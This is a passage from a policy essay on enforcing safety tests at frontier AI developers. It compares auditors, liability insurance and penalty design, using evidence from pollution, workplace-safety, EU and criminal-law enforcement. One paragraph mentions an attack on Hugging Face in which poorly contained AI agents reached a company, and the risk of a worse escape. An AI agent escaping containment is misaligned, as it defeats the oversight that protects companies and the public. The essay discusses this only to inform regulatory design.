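Newsom had also asked for advice on stationing IVOs inside frontier laboratories, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. An on-site auditor would notice a missing test more easily. It would also work beside the developer's staff every day, so checks on its independence would matter more.

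Other governments are considering similar systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would report to federal overseers (Weil, 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Connecticut has created a pilot program for up to five IVOs, whose certification would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs under such schemes. He also doubts that licensing would solve the problem, because a government able to judge whether an IVO was too lenient would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the private sector.

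This objection is weaker for simple violations, since a public inspector needs little expertise to check whether an auditor asked for a test log.

### Fining auditors for what they miss

A government could also fine careless auditors. In an extension of Bova's model, auditors paid a penalty if they failed to prevent a disaster. A large enough penalty eliminated low-quality auditing except where the risk was very low.

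Fining careless auditors is attractive because it should take a much smaller penalty to deter them than to deter developers. In the earlier example, a developer gained $92 million by skipping a three-week test, and with the poor auditor it took a $920 million penalty to deter it. If an auditor saves $1 million by not looking properly, and the government discovers one careless audit in ten, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

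But a $10 million penalty could bankrupt a small auditor, and an auditor with only $3 million cannot pay more than that. Even a high-quality auditor, with a detection rate of 0.6, misses two in five violations. If it risked ruin each time, it might prefer other work. Bova and his coauthors warn that nobody would be willing to audit if penalties often fell on high-quality auditors. They would protect an auditor that had done everything it could and had not overstated its confidence. A government could inspect working papers to help tell such an auditor from a careless one.

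A penalty that applies only after a disaster may also fail to deter careless audits, because auditors may not expect a disaster during their careers. A smaller fine for accepting a summary instead of test logs could apply every year.

### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil would replace IVOs with insurers. The government would require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm the developer causes to others. The insurer would assess the developer before selling it a policy, monitor it afterwards, and could make coverage depend on fixing safety problems. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO or hire an independent evaluator. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client to a competitor if it overestimated the risk.

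The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims. Weil thinks the government would not need to know which models were safe. The developer would remain liable for the harm it caused, whereas the early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

Weil relies partly on the history of product safety. Fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned, needed honest tests of electrical equipment, so they backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894. Car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates the safety of cars. These examples don't show how much insurance reduced accidents. Manufacturers now pay for Underwriters Laboratories' tests themselves. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt. Like Scholl, he expects AI customers to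 be less demanding, because much of the harm would fall on others.

Insurers would be better at pricing harm than at enforcing a particular commitment. Suppose that skipping the biological-weapons test raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim by 0.2 percentage points. The insurer's expected claims rise by $2 million, which it could cover by raising the premium by the same amount. A developer that gains $92 million by skipping the test would pay the higher premium. The insurer could deter the developer by refusing coverage, which would keep it off the market, but the insurer has little reason to refuse if the higher premium fully compensates it.

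The premium would have more effect for more frequent harms. If careless containment of AI agents raised the chance of a $200 million claim by 20 percentage points, the premium would rise by $40 million a year. The developer could then save money by improving its test environment, even if no law specified how.

People often object that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that insurance pools formed in 1957 covered nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can charge more where the risk is unclear. A developer could therefore lower its premium by giving evaluators better access. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but covering a chatbot's errors is a much smaller commitment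 than covering a frontier developer's worst accidents. With perhaps five developers to insure, a single large claim could also exceed many years of premiums.

AI also changes quickly, so an insurance policy could soon be out of date. Weil proposes that insurers cover the whole company for a year at a time and reassess it after a major change, such as a large new training run or the public release of a model's weights. Ordinary updates would fall under the existing policy, so the developer would have a reason to describe a major change as an ordinary update. Google and its critics have already disagreed over whether Deep Think was a new model.

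Weil is less concerned about cost, because an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums. If a developer has to change its plans because nobody will insure them cheaply, he considers that a success. Insurance that covered all losses could make developers careless, so he wants them to bear part of each loss.

The most serious difficulty is that a catastrophe could be too large for any insurer to pay for. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a catastrophe has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about its full cost. Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect such risks. He would require insurers to disclose their assessments and accept liability for false ones, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

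He expects some overlap, because secure test environments and protection against theft reduce both ordinary and catastrophic risks. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the weak containment that let agents reach one company could also contribute to a much worse escape. The overlap is smaller for biological weapons. A test for that risk may not reduce ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little financial reason to require it.

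For these largest risks, Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. Developers could also share the cost of any catastrophe one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Each developer would then have a financial interest in whether its rivals ran their tests, but would still need someone with access to check.

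## Likelihood and size of penalties: evidence from other regulated sectors

In the compliance condition, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the gap between a violator's chance of being penalized and a compliant developer's, but real companies may respond more strongly to one than the other. The best available evidence comes from sectors where regulators have fined polluters, inspected dangerous workplaces and publicized violations for decades. Most studies of these sectors examine either the likelihood of a penalty or its size, so ranking the two means comparing results from quite different settings.

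### How one fine affects other companies

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States, using data from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting how much pollution it could release into the water and had to report its releases every month. Regulators therefore learned of most violations without looking for them, but rarely punished them. The data contain 423 violations and only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

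The researchers compared mills' violation rates in the year after a fine against any mill in the state with their rates at other times. They allowed for differences between mills, including how often each one polluted and was inspected. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In the second year, the statewide effect fell to less than half its original size.

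Shimshack and Ward argue that a fine on one mill influenced other mills, which paid nothing, because they were unsure how willing the regulator was to punish them and learned from what happened to others. Because the mills reported on themselves, the steps in the chain from violation to sanction that an auditor would normally perform were almost complete. Enforcement was the weak step, and one fine was enough to raise every mill's estimate of qV. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection had some effect, but much less than an additional fine.

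Shimshack and Ward also estimated that a 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by 0.11 percent. At that rate, doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7 percent. This estimate is too weak to show that the existence of a fine matters far more than its size. Their measure treats a year without fines as having a fine of zero, so the 0.11 figure largely reflects the difference between some fine and none. The sample of 24 fines also allows little comparison between large and small ones.

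There are two other reasons for caution. A regulator that fined a mill may also have become stricter in ways the data do not record. And because the mills reported their own pollution, a fine might have led them to misreport more rather than pollute less. The researchers checked for this and found that, after a fine, mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present. They add that employees can go to prison for falsifying reports, whereas the pollution fines posed no personal risk to them.

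### Larger penalties and escalating ones

Direct evidence on the size of penalties is harder to find. Shimshack and Ward cite a 2002 study by Stafford, which found that companies committed fewer hazardous-waste violations after a rule change raised the maximum penalty. Stafford compared violations before and after the change but had no data on the penalties regulators imposed. Companies may have responded to the higher maximum, or to something else that changed at about the same time.

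Regulators can also increase penalties by reserving the largest ones for companies that repeatedly break the rules. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does this with air pollution. The agency designates repeat offenders as "high priority violators", which then face more inspections and higher fines.

An earlier draft, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019), describes a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, during work on the plant, someone closed a valve that should have been open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants. Regulators classified the refinery as a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, they fined it twice the usual amount. The extra scrutiny continued until the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, and it lost its high priority violator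 status in 2013.

Every plant was subject to escalation, so the researchers had no comparison group. They used records of inspections, fines and investments, covering seven years and more than 2.5 million plant-quarters, to estimate how much plants wanted to avoid each of these, and then simulated how plants would behave under different rules. In the simulations, pollution damage was 164 percent higher when all violators faced the same fines and total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its actual level without escalation required more than six times as much in fines.

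These figures depend on the model, and the draft put the increase in pollution damage at 267 percent. The reason for the effect is more certain than its size. A plant pays little for a first violation but knows that each further one will cost more until it fixes the problem, so the same total amount of fines deters more. The draft also estimated that plants disliked high priority status itself as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it damaged their reputation in the community.

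Escalation raises both the likelihood and the size of penalties for the same plants at the same time, so the study cannot show which matters more. It suggests that making penalties larger eventually stops helping. In the draft, making fines rise even more steeply for high-priority violators had only a small effect on pollution, similar to the penalty saturation in Lin and colleagues' model.

New York and Illinois will also fine repeat violators more, but even the maximum fine for a repeat violation is far below what a developer could gain by skipping a test.

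### More inspections

The strongest evidence against the importance of likelihood seems to come from India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report on their work with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at industrial plants chosen at random from a group. The plants' compliance increased only slightly. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of plants that a regulator had chosen to inspect, because regulators tend to visit the dirtiest ones.

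Doubling inspections need not double the chance of punishment, however, because an inspection is only one step toward a sanction. The regulator already inspected the plants it expected to pollute most as often as ten times a year, while it inspected half of all plants less than once a year. The additional random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did. If the regulator punished mainly extreme violators, as it did in the Gujarat auditor experiment, the owner of a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to fear another visit.

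In simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The main reason to doubt this finding is that it comes from a model fitted to the experiment and was not tested directly. The researchers also found that the regulator chose plants well but had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

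Inspections of American workplaces have had clearer effects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 employers in dangerous industries that California's safety agency inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar employers that it did not inspect. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 percent, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that employment, sales or the companies' survival suffered.

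Levine (2012) explained to Congress why the random selection mattered. Injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise, so an inspector who visits because of a serious accident may get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. He called a randomized trial the "gold standard" of evaluation. The Department of Labor was more cautious in its review of the study. It rated the evidence "moderate", which seems fair because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the 409 employers and had to build a comparison group by matching.

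Between 2001 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, which produced a proper comparison group. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 of these workplaces. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

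That figure understates the effect of an inspection because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the workplaces it had selected and later inspected about a quarter of those it had not. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $1,400 for each injury prevented. As in India, the choice of whom to inspect mattered a great deal, since OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where visits were likely to help most.

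The 9 percent reduction in injuries and the two-thirds reduction in pollution violations are not directly comparable. Injuries depend partly on luck, and even a workplace that obeys every rule will have some. The injury studies also compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so they miss any effect on neighboring workplaces. Some of the improvement may also come from inspectors pointing out hazards that employers were glad to fix, rather than from fear of punishment. An auditor could help a frontier developer in the same way, for example by noticing that its test environment was insecure.

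### Publicity

In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about employers that owed large penalties. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations and owed almost the same amount, but OSHA was far more likely to issue press releases about those above it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this difference to isolate the effect of publicity on other workplaces nearby.

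The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that after an OSHA press release, violations fell by 73 percent at similar workplaces within about three miles. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. Johnson's (2022) slides on the study show that employers up to 50 kilometers away also improved.

Publicity could have worked by raising either the perceived likelihood of a penalty or its size. Nearby employers who saw a news story might learn that OSHA was active in the area and raise their estimate of the chance of a fine. They might also learn that a fine now came with public embarrassment, which would make the penalty larger. Johnson's evidence favors size as the explanation. Employers improved only where unions were strong, which suggests that they feared workers would use the bad publicity to demand concessions. If employers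 had learned only that a fine was more likely, union strength should have mattered less.

The study is most informative about penalties near $40,000, and its result may not hold without active unions and local newspapers. Frontier developers have other reasons to fear publicity. Their researchers have rare skills and can easily move to a rival, so some might leave after a public finding that their company had skipped a safety test. But national newspapers already follow these companies closely, so one more announcement would probably surprise fewer people than OSHA's press releases did.

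### Fines based on turnover

All of these fines would be minor expenses for a large technology company. The European Union has tried to address this by tying maximum fines to worldwide annual turnover, at 4 percent for misusing personal data and 10 percent for breaking competition law. The AI Act does the same, with a maximum of 3 percent. Because these laws apply to all the large companies at once, there is no comparison group, and the best evidence on how companies behave after a fine comes from individual cases.

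In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. The fine was about 3 percent of the previous year's revenue at Google's parent company, so the case shows what a fine of the AI Act's maximum size might do. The Commission also threatened further penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover if Google did not stop within 90 days. Google then let rival shopping services bid for places in a box on its results page that had shown only its own service. Rivals complained that this was still unfair. In March 2025, the Commission preliminarily found, under a newer law, that Google was still favoring its own services, including shopping.

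Meta's response to a data-protection fine was slower. When the EU's data-protection law took effect in May 2018, campaigners immediately complained about how Facebook and Instagram justified personalized advertising. Meta argued that its contract with users allowed the advertising. Ireland's regulator rejected this argument and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaint. The fine was less than 0.5% of Meta's revenue the previous year.

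Meta kept its personalised advertising but changed the legal justification in April 2023, claiming "legitimate interests". In July, the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument and Norway's regulator temporarily banned the practice. In November, Meta began asking European users for their consent, but those who refused had to pay for a subscription. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 because this choice did not satisfy the Digital Markets Act.

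Both companies changed their practices, but each seems to have looked for the smallest change it could defend. A frontier developer that rewrites its safety framework after a fine would be doing something similar. How much the fines contributed is also unclear, because court rulings and orders came at around the same time. Meta's case shows that a high legal maximum may have little immediate effect when enforcers take years to impose a penalty and then impose only a fraction of that maximum.

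### Certainty and severity in criminal law

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of the research, supports a narrower version of this finding. The chance of being caught seems to deter people, but there is much less evidence that making long prison sentences longer does.

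The mill study appears to fit this finding, but several likely reasons for the finding apply poorly to companies. Many offenders act on impulse and do not know what sentence they would face, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers who know the maximum fine. Offenders may also hardly consider the tenth year of a prison sentence because it is a decade away, but a large fine is usually due all at once.

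The size of the existing penalty matters even more. A prison sentence is usually severe compared with what a burglar gains, so lengthening it adds little to an already large threat. California's maximum fine is about 1 percent of the $92 million that the developer in the earlier example gained by skipping a test. The criminal evidence is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of raising a penalty from so low a level.

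The finding may apply better to the managers who make the decision, since they do not pay the company's fine and may have left before a court imposes it. A manager who skips a test could still lose her job as soon as someone discovers the omission, whatever the company is fined, so the chance of discovery could easily matter more to her than the size of the fine.

### What carries over to frontier AI

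On balance, the field studies suggest that compliance depends more on the likelihood of an actual sanction than on its size. One modest fine changed behavior across a whole state, while doubling inspections in India achieved little. But frontier AI differs from papermaking and factory work in ways that could change this conclusion.

Because there are so few frontier developers, making penalties more likely should work better than making them larger. The mill study covered 23 regulatory jurisdictions with an average of about nine mills each, so its groups of companies were not much larger than the group of frontier developers. If California fined one developer, the others would know within hours, and the mills' response suggests that they would all raise their estimate of qV. They would lower it if a well-known violation went unpunished. Becker preferred rare, large fines because catching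 offenders is expensive, but this reason is weaker when there are few companies to monitor. Auditing 20 major releases a year at about $1 million each would cost about $20 million, a small sum for this industry, though finding enough auditors would be harder. The government could also inspect every developer, whereas regulators in India had to guess which companies to inspect.

The gains a developer can make from speed are a reason to focus on the size of penalties rather than their likelihood, at least until the penalty exceeds the gain. A $48,000 fine could influence a paper mill because breaking a pollution limit for a month probably saved the mill fairly little. The next table shows how large the gap between qV and qC would have to be to deter a developer from skipping a three-week test. It uses the two invented gains from earlier, one without a rival about to launch and one with, and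 assumes that the enforcer always imposes the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Gap needed for a $92 million gain | Gap needed for a $302 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | No gap is enough | No gap is enough |
| $3 million (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | No gap is enough | No gap is enough |
| $300 million (EU, turnover of $10 billion) | 0.31 | No gap is enough |
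| $1.4 billion (EU, turnover of $47 billion) | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Better auditors could make a difference only under the EU's fines, where the middling auditor's gap of 0.45 would be enough in every case except the $302 million gain with a $300 million fine. A legislature whose maximum fine is far below the gain should therefore raise that maximum before expecting much from a higher chance of detection. The EPA deals with this problem by basing part of each fine on what the plant gained from the violation, as Blundell and colleagues' draft explains. An AI law could do the same, and fines would then rise automatically during a race. However, the enforcer would have to estimate what a three-week lead was worth, and the developer would dispute the estimate.

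When harm is rare and possibly irreversible, regulators have more reason to increase the likelihood of penalties than their size, and especially to increase the likelihood of discovering a violation before release. Workplace injuries are frequent enough for OSHA to see whether its inspections work and to improve them. By contrast, a government might not learn that it had failed to enforce testing of AI models for biological-weapons risks until after a catastrophe. By then, even the largest fine could not undo the damage, and the developer might be unable to pay it.

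This difference also weakens the case for a mild first penalty. The Texas refinery could pay a fine for a leak and repair its equipment, but a developer whose first violation contributed to a pandemic would have no such opportunity. Escalating penalties would still suit violations that an auditor catches early, such as a missing test for a model that turns out to be harmless. For a dangerous model, holding back the release until the developer had run the test would be safer, and would also remove most of what the developer hoped to gain by skipping it.

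Yearly changes to safety standards are another reason to make penalties more likely rather than larger, but they also make this harder to do. A mill's permit contained a numerical limit, so other mills could tell fairly clearly from a fine what the regulator would punish, but much of the fine's effect had gone by the second year. If a developer is fined for skipping a test that the industry has since replaced, its rivals learn less about how the enforcer will treat the new test. Frequent audits with modest penalties would show developers what the current standard requires before much is at stake. But auditors have to keep up with the same changes. An auditor who knew exactly which logs to request for last year's biological-weapons test might need months to learn how to check its replacement, and a larger fine would not make a skipped test easier to find in the meantime.

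## Why enforcers may impose harsh penalties less often

A larger fine can also make an enforcer less willing to punish a skipped test that an auditor has found. Officials and judges know how large the fine is, and they may respond by demanding stronger proof or settling for less. The larger fine then deters less than its size suggests, and possibly less than a smaller one would. The compliance condition leaves out this effect because it assumes that the probability of a sanction doesn't depend on its size, so that multiplying the fine by ten multiplies deterrence by ten.

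### Andreoni's argument

Becker's case for rare but enormous fines assumes that a government can choose the size of a fine and the chance of imposing it independently. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, objected that this is impossible where courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the probability of conviction then falls as the penalty rises. The reasoning has four steps:

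1. The evidence is uncertain. An enforcer who learns that a test log is missing can't be sure whether the developer skipped the test or misfiled the log.
2. Punishing an innocent developer does more harm the larger the penalty is.
3. Letting a guilty developer go does about the same harm whatever the penalty would have been.
4. The enforcer therefore requires stronger evidence for a larger penalty, and imposes it less often.

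A formula from Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, makes this precise. Let x be the probability that the accused is guilty, A the harm of letting a guilty party go, and α the weight that the enforcer gives to a wrongful fine. The enforcer imposes the fine F if the expected harm of punishing is no greater than the expected harm of not punishing:

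(1 − x) × α × F ≤ x × A

Solving for x gives the proof that the enforcer requires:

x ≥ αF / (αF + A)

Suppose A is $100 million and α is 1, so the enforcer minds a dollar of wrongful fines as much as a dollar of unpunished harm. It then needs to be 50 percent sure before imposing a $100 million fine, 75 percent sure for $300 million and 91 percent sure for $1 billion. A risk-averse enforcer has a higher α because it gives extra weight to the chance of a mistaken or damaging sanction. If α were 10, it would need to be 91 percent sure even for the $100 million fine.

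The fines in the new AI laws are civil, so the criminal standard of reasonable doubt does not apply to them. But a regulator could still privately require more certainty than the law does before it opens a case. According to a summary of Andreoni's later research, posted on the grant-listing site Grantome, the reasonable doubt standard also influences prosecutors in plea bargaining.

### When a larger penalty deters less

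A violator's expected penalty is qV × F. Raising F by 1 percent increases the expected penalty if qV falls by less than 1 percent, and reduces it if qV falls by more. A tenfold increase in F reduces the expected penalty if the enforcer then imposes it less than a tenth as often. For example, a $100 million fine imposed on 60 percent of violators costs them $60 million on average, while a $1 billion fine imposed on 5 percent costs them $50 million, so the smaller fine deters more.

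This comparison leaves out wrongful sanctions, which stricter proof also reduces. Suppose enforcers fined 12 percent of compliant developers under the looser standard and only 0.1 percent under the stricter one. The gap between a violator's chance of being fined (qV) and a compliant developer's (qC) is then 0.48 for the $100 million fine and 0.049 for the $1 billion fine. Deterrence equals the fine multiplied by this gap, so it is $48 million for the smaller fine and $49 million for the larger one. The larger fine now deters slightly more, although violators pay less on average. A larger penalty reduces deterrence only if a 1 percent increase in the penalty narrows the gap by more than 1 percent.

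Whether it does so depends heavily on the auditor's evidence. For example, the enforcer with an α of 1 might examine a group of developers, half of whom have skipped a test. The auditor scores each case by how strongly the evidence points to a violation. Chance variation in the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, violators score 1 point higher than compliant developers if the auditor's evidence is weak and 3 points higher if it is strong.

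| Evidence | Fine | Proof required | qV | qC | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $100 million | 50% | 0.69 | 0.31 | $38 million |
| Weak | $1 billion | 91% | 0.036 | 0.003 | $33 million |
| Strong | $100 million | 50% | 0.93 | 0.07 | $87 million |
| Strong | $1 billion | 91% | 0.77 | 0.01 | $756 million |

The tenfold fine increases deterrence almost ninefold when the evidence is strong, but reduces it when the evidence is weak, because the enforcer then almost never reaches the certainty it requires to impose the larger fine. The numbers are invented, but they show why a legislature needs to know how good the auditors are before it can judge a proposed fine.

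### A laboratory test

The calculation assumes that half of developers commit violations regardless of the size of the fine. If a larger fine deters some of them, a missing log is more likely to be an innocent mistake, which gives the enforcer another reason to hesitate before imposing the fine. Feess and colleagues ran an experiment with 144 people in Bonn, most of them students, to test how both potential violators and enforcers respond to larger fines.

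The experimenters paired each potential violator with a judge and set aside 2,400 points (€4.80) per pair for a children's charity. The potential violator could take the donation, and if they left it, it might still disappear by chance. The judge saw only whether the donation was gone, and could then impose a fine, which went to the charity. Judges earned the same whatever they decided.

Each participant faced fines of 1,200 and 3,600 points, and a chance of accidental loss of either zero or 50 percent. With no accidental losses, a missing donation proved theft. With a 50 percent chance, it was ambiguous, like a missing test log. In half the sessions, violators said what they would do for every possible number of punishing judges, from 0 to 12. This let the researchers separate the effect of the fine itself from the effect of the judges' response to it. The results with accidental losses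 were:

| | Fine of 1,200 | Fine of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who punished | 58% | 31% |
| Violators who took the donation | 34.4% | 27.3% |
| Violators who would have taken it if 58% of judges had punished | 34.4% | 12.1% |

Tripling the fine would have reduced theft by 22 percentage points if judges had punished as often as before, but they punished less often, so theft fell by only 7 points. The abstract of the version published in 2018 calls the deterrent effect "far less pronounced" under uncertainty. The experiment supports Andreoni's claim that larger penalties make punishment rarer, but not his stronger conclusion that they may encourage crime.

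However, the larger fine made stealing more profitable on average. A punished thief lost the donation and also paid the fine, so when judges punished less often, thieves were more likely to keep the donation and avoid the fine. At the actual rates of punishment, taking the donation was worth about 650 points more than leaving it when the fine was small, and about 1,100 points more when the fine was large. Participants still stole less under the large fine. They may have feared losing 3,600 points when they had started with 2,400, although a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not significantly predict who stole.

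The other half of the sessions shows why judges punished less often. In these sessions, judges said what they would do for each possible number of thieves. The share who punished fell from 79.4 to 48.5 percent when the fine tripled, but only 3.6 percentage points of this fall came directly from the size of the fine. The rest came because the larger fine reduced the number of thieves from about nine in 12 to five in 12, which made a missing donation more likely to be an accident. The direct effect was larger when theft and accident were equally likely, with 18 of 34 judges willing to punish with the small fine and 14 of 33 with the large one. Most of the judges' leniency was therefore a sensible response to less theft, rather than timidity about imposing a large fine.

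Removing uncertainty about whether a loss was accidental affected theft much more than tripling the fine did. Under the small fine, theft fell from 34.4 to 3.0 percent when accidental losses were impossible. In that condition, judges punished at almost the same rate under both fines (86 and 83 percent). No AI auditor could eliminate all doubt, but this is good experimental evidence that better proof makes enforcers more willing to use a harsh penalty.

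The results may depend on who the judges are. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014) found that about 20 percent of judges never punished and 4 percent always did. Their model predicts that a larger fine increases violations if enough judges strongly dislike punishing the innocent. In another experiment, Baumann and Friehe found no difference in how often people punished at different sanction levels.

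These experiments also had only one decision-maker between the violation and the fine. A case against a frontier developer passes through several, and their reluctance to impose a larger fine compounds. Suppose that tripling a $100 million fine lowers the chance that an auditor reports a violation it has found from 0.7 to 0.5, the chance that an enforcer then brings a case from 0.6 to 0.35, and the chance that a court upholds the fine from 0.9 to 0.6. Any one of these reductions alone would still leave the expected penalty higher than before, but together they lower it from about $38 million to $32 million.

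### Courts that dislike punishment

A court that finds a penalty too harsh may convict the offender of a lesser offense instead of acquitting, as Garoupa points out in *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment*. The equivalent in an AI case would be to treat a skipped test as a failure to keep proper records.

In Garoupa's example, an offense causes harm of 100 and the maximum fine is 2,000. A 5 percent chance of that fine makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If courts refuse to impose more than 500, the chance has to rise to 20 percent to keep the expected fine equal to the harm. But detection costs money, and each offender caught pays only a quarter as much. Garoupa shows that the government's best response may be to set the chance below 10 percent, which makes the expected fine less than 50. Courts' leniency can therefore also lead the government to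 look for fewer violations.

The best historical evidence comes from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) studied trials there between 1772 and 1871, as Britain abolished the death penalty for one offense after another. AEA's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) reports that abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points. The chance also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to its colonies. Both effects lasted. Their size does not carry over to AI, because a company's fine is unlikely to arouse as much sympathy as a hanging. But they show that real decision-makers respond to a penalty even when it is not supposed to affect their verdict.

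### The argument for looser proof

The economist Steven Landsburg reached the opposite conclusion about what jurors should do. In The Big Questions' *How to Be Reasonable*, he argues that the harsher the punishment, the weaker the evidence jurors should accept. He reasons that a light punishment deters too few crimes to justify convicting an innocent person, while a severe one may deter enough to justify several wrongful convictions.

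His model compares convicting every suspect with convicting none. Suppose each crime harms its victim by 100 and benefits the criminal by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each crime produces two suspects, one of them innocent, and the evidence against both is the same. If the court never convicts, every possible crime takes place, with an average net harm of 50. If it always convicts, people commit only crimes whose benefit exceeds the punishment, but each of those crimes leads to two punishments, which also count as harm. The average net harm per possible crime is then 58.5 with a punishment of 10 and 34 with a punishment of 80. Always convicting does less harm than never convicting if the punishment is above about 67, or about 89 if there are five suspects for each crime.

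Landsburg calls the model too simple to provide useful cutoffs. It treats punishment as a pure loss to society, which fits prison better than fines. One reader noted that if punishment were a fine, which only transfers money, the model would imply that courts should convict everyone. Landsburg also acknowledges that real cases vary in strength, so a court could deter some crime while convicting only on strong evidence.

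Landsburg and Andreoni can both be right, because Landsburg describes what a juror ought to do and Andreoni describes what decision-makers tend to do. They also differ over the harm of letting a violator go. Landsburg includes the future crimes that a conviction would have deterred, so this harm grows with the penalty. A juror who decides only one case may ignore those crimes, but a regulator that deals with the same five developers every year has more reason to consider them. But Landsburg's argument is weaker for AI audits in another respect. His model assumes that people can't affect their risk of wrongful conviction by obeying the law, but a developer has less reason to comply if it is likely to be fined anyway.

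*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) recommends combining larger sanctions with stricter proof. If a government raises both so that deterrence stays the same, innocent people have less to fear, and the law discourages fewer harmless activities. For example, a $100 million fine imposed on 60 percent of violators and 6 percent of compliant developers would cost violators $60 million on average and compliant developers $6 million. A $1 billion fine imposed on 6 percent of violators and 0.2 percent of compliant developers would still cost violators $60 million on average, but compliant developers only $2 million. In Kaplow's model, the government sets the standard of proof, so it can avoid raising it too far. Andreoni's problem arises when each enforcer chooses its own standard.

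### Other reasons for caution

Even an enforcer that is certain of a violation may avoid a harsh penalty because it fears losing in court, destroying the company or provoking a political backlash.

**Losing in court.** A larger penalty gives the developer more reason to fight. Spending $50 million on legal work to lower the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points is worthwhile if the fine is $1 billion, but not if it is $100 million. *New Insights into the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Snyder, 1989) found that after the United States made price-fixing a felony in 1974, defendants pleaded not guilty more often and the government had more difficulty winning convictions. Snyder also argues that the stiffer penalties deterred price-fixing, so prosecutors' difficulties don't show that the change failed.

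The threat of a legal challenge can also reduce a fine before the enforcer imposes it. In July 2019, Britain's data-protection regulator announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a theft of customers' data. In October 2020, after long submissions from the airline, the regulator fined it £20 million. The airline had objected to the regulator's use of an unpublished draft procedure that based fines on turnover, and the regulator did not rely on that procedure when it set the final amount. The pandemic's damage to the airline's business accounted for only £4 million of the reduction.

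**A harsh penalty can destroy the company.** Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and shredded tons of documents as Enron collapsed in 2001. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. By August it had stopped auditing public companies, and in 2005 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the judge had misinstructed the jury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*. The reversal came too late to help Andersen, which had employed 85,000 people worldwide, according to its trial lawyer, quoted by Totenberg (2005) in *Supreme Court Throws Out Arthur Andersen Conviction*.

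The court fined Andersen only $500,000. Losing the right to audit public companies was a far larger penalty, and *Indicting Corporations Revisited* attributes that loss to the conviction. But the firm was already failing. Enron had dismissed Andersen in January 2002, and Andersen had begun to break up its American business two months before the verdict.

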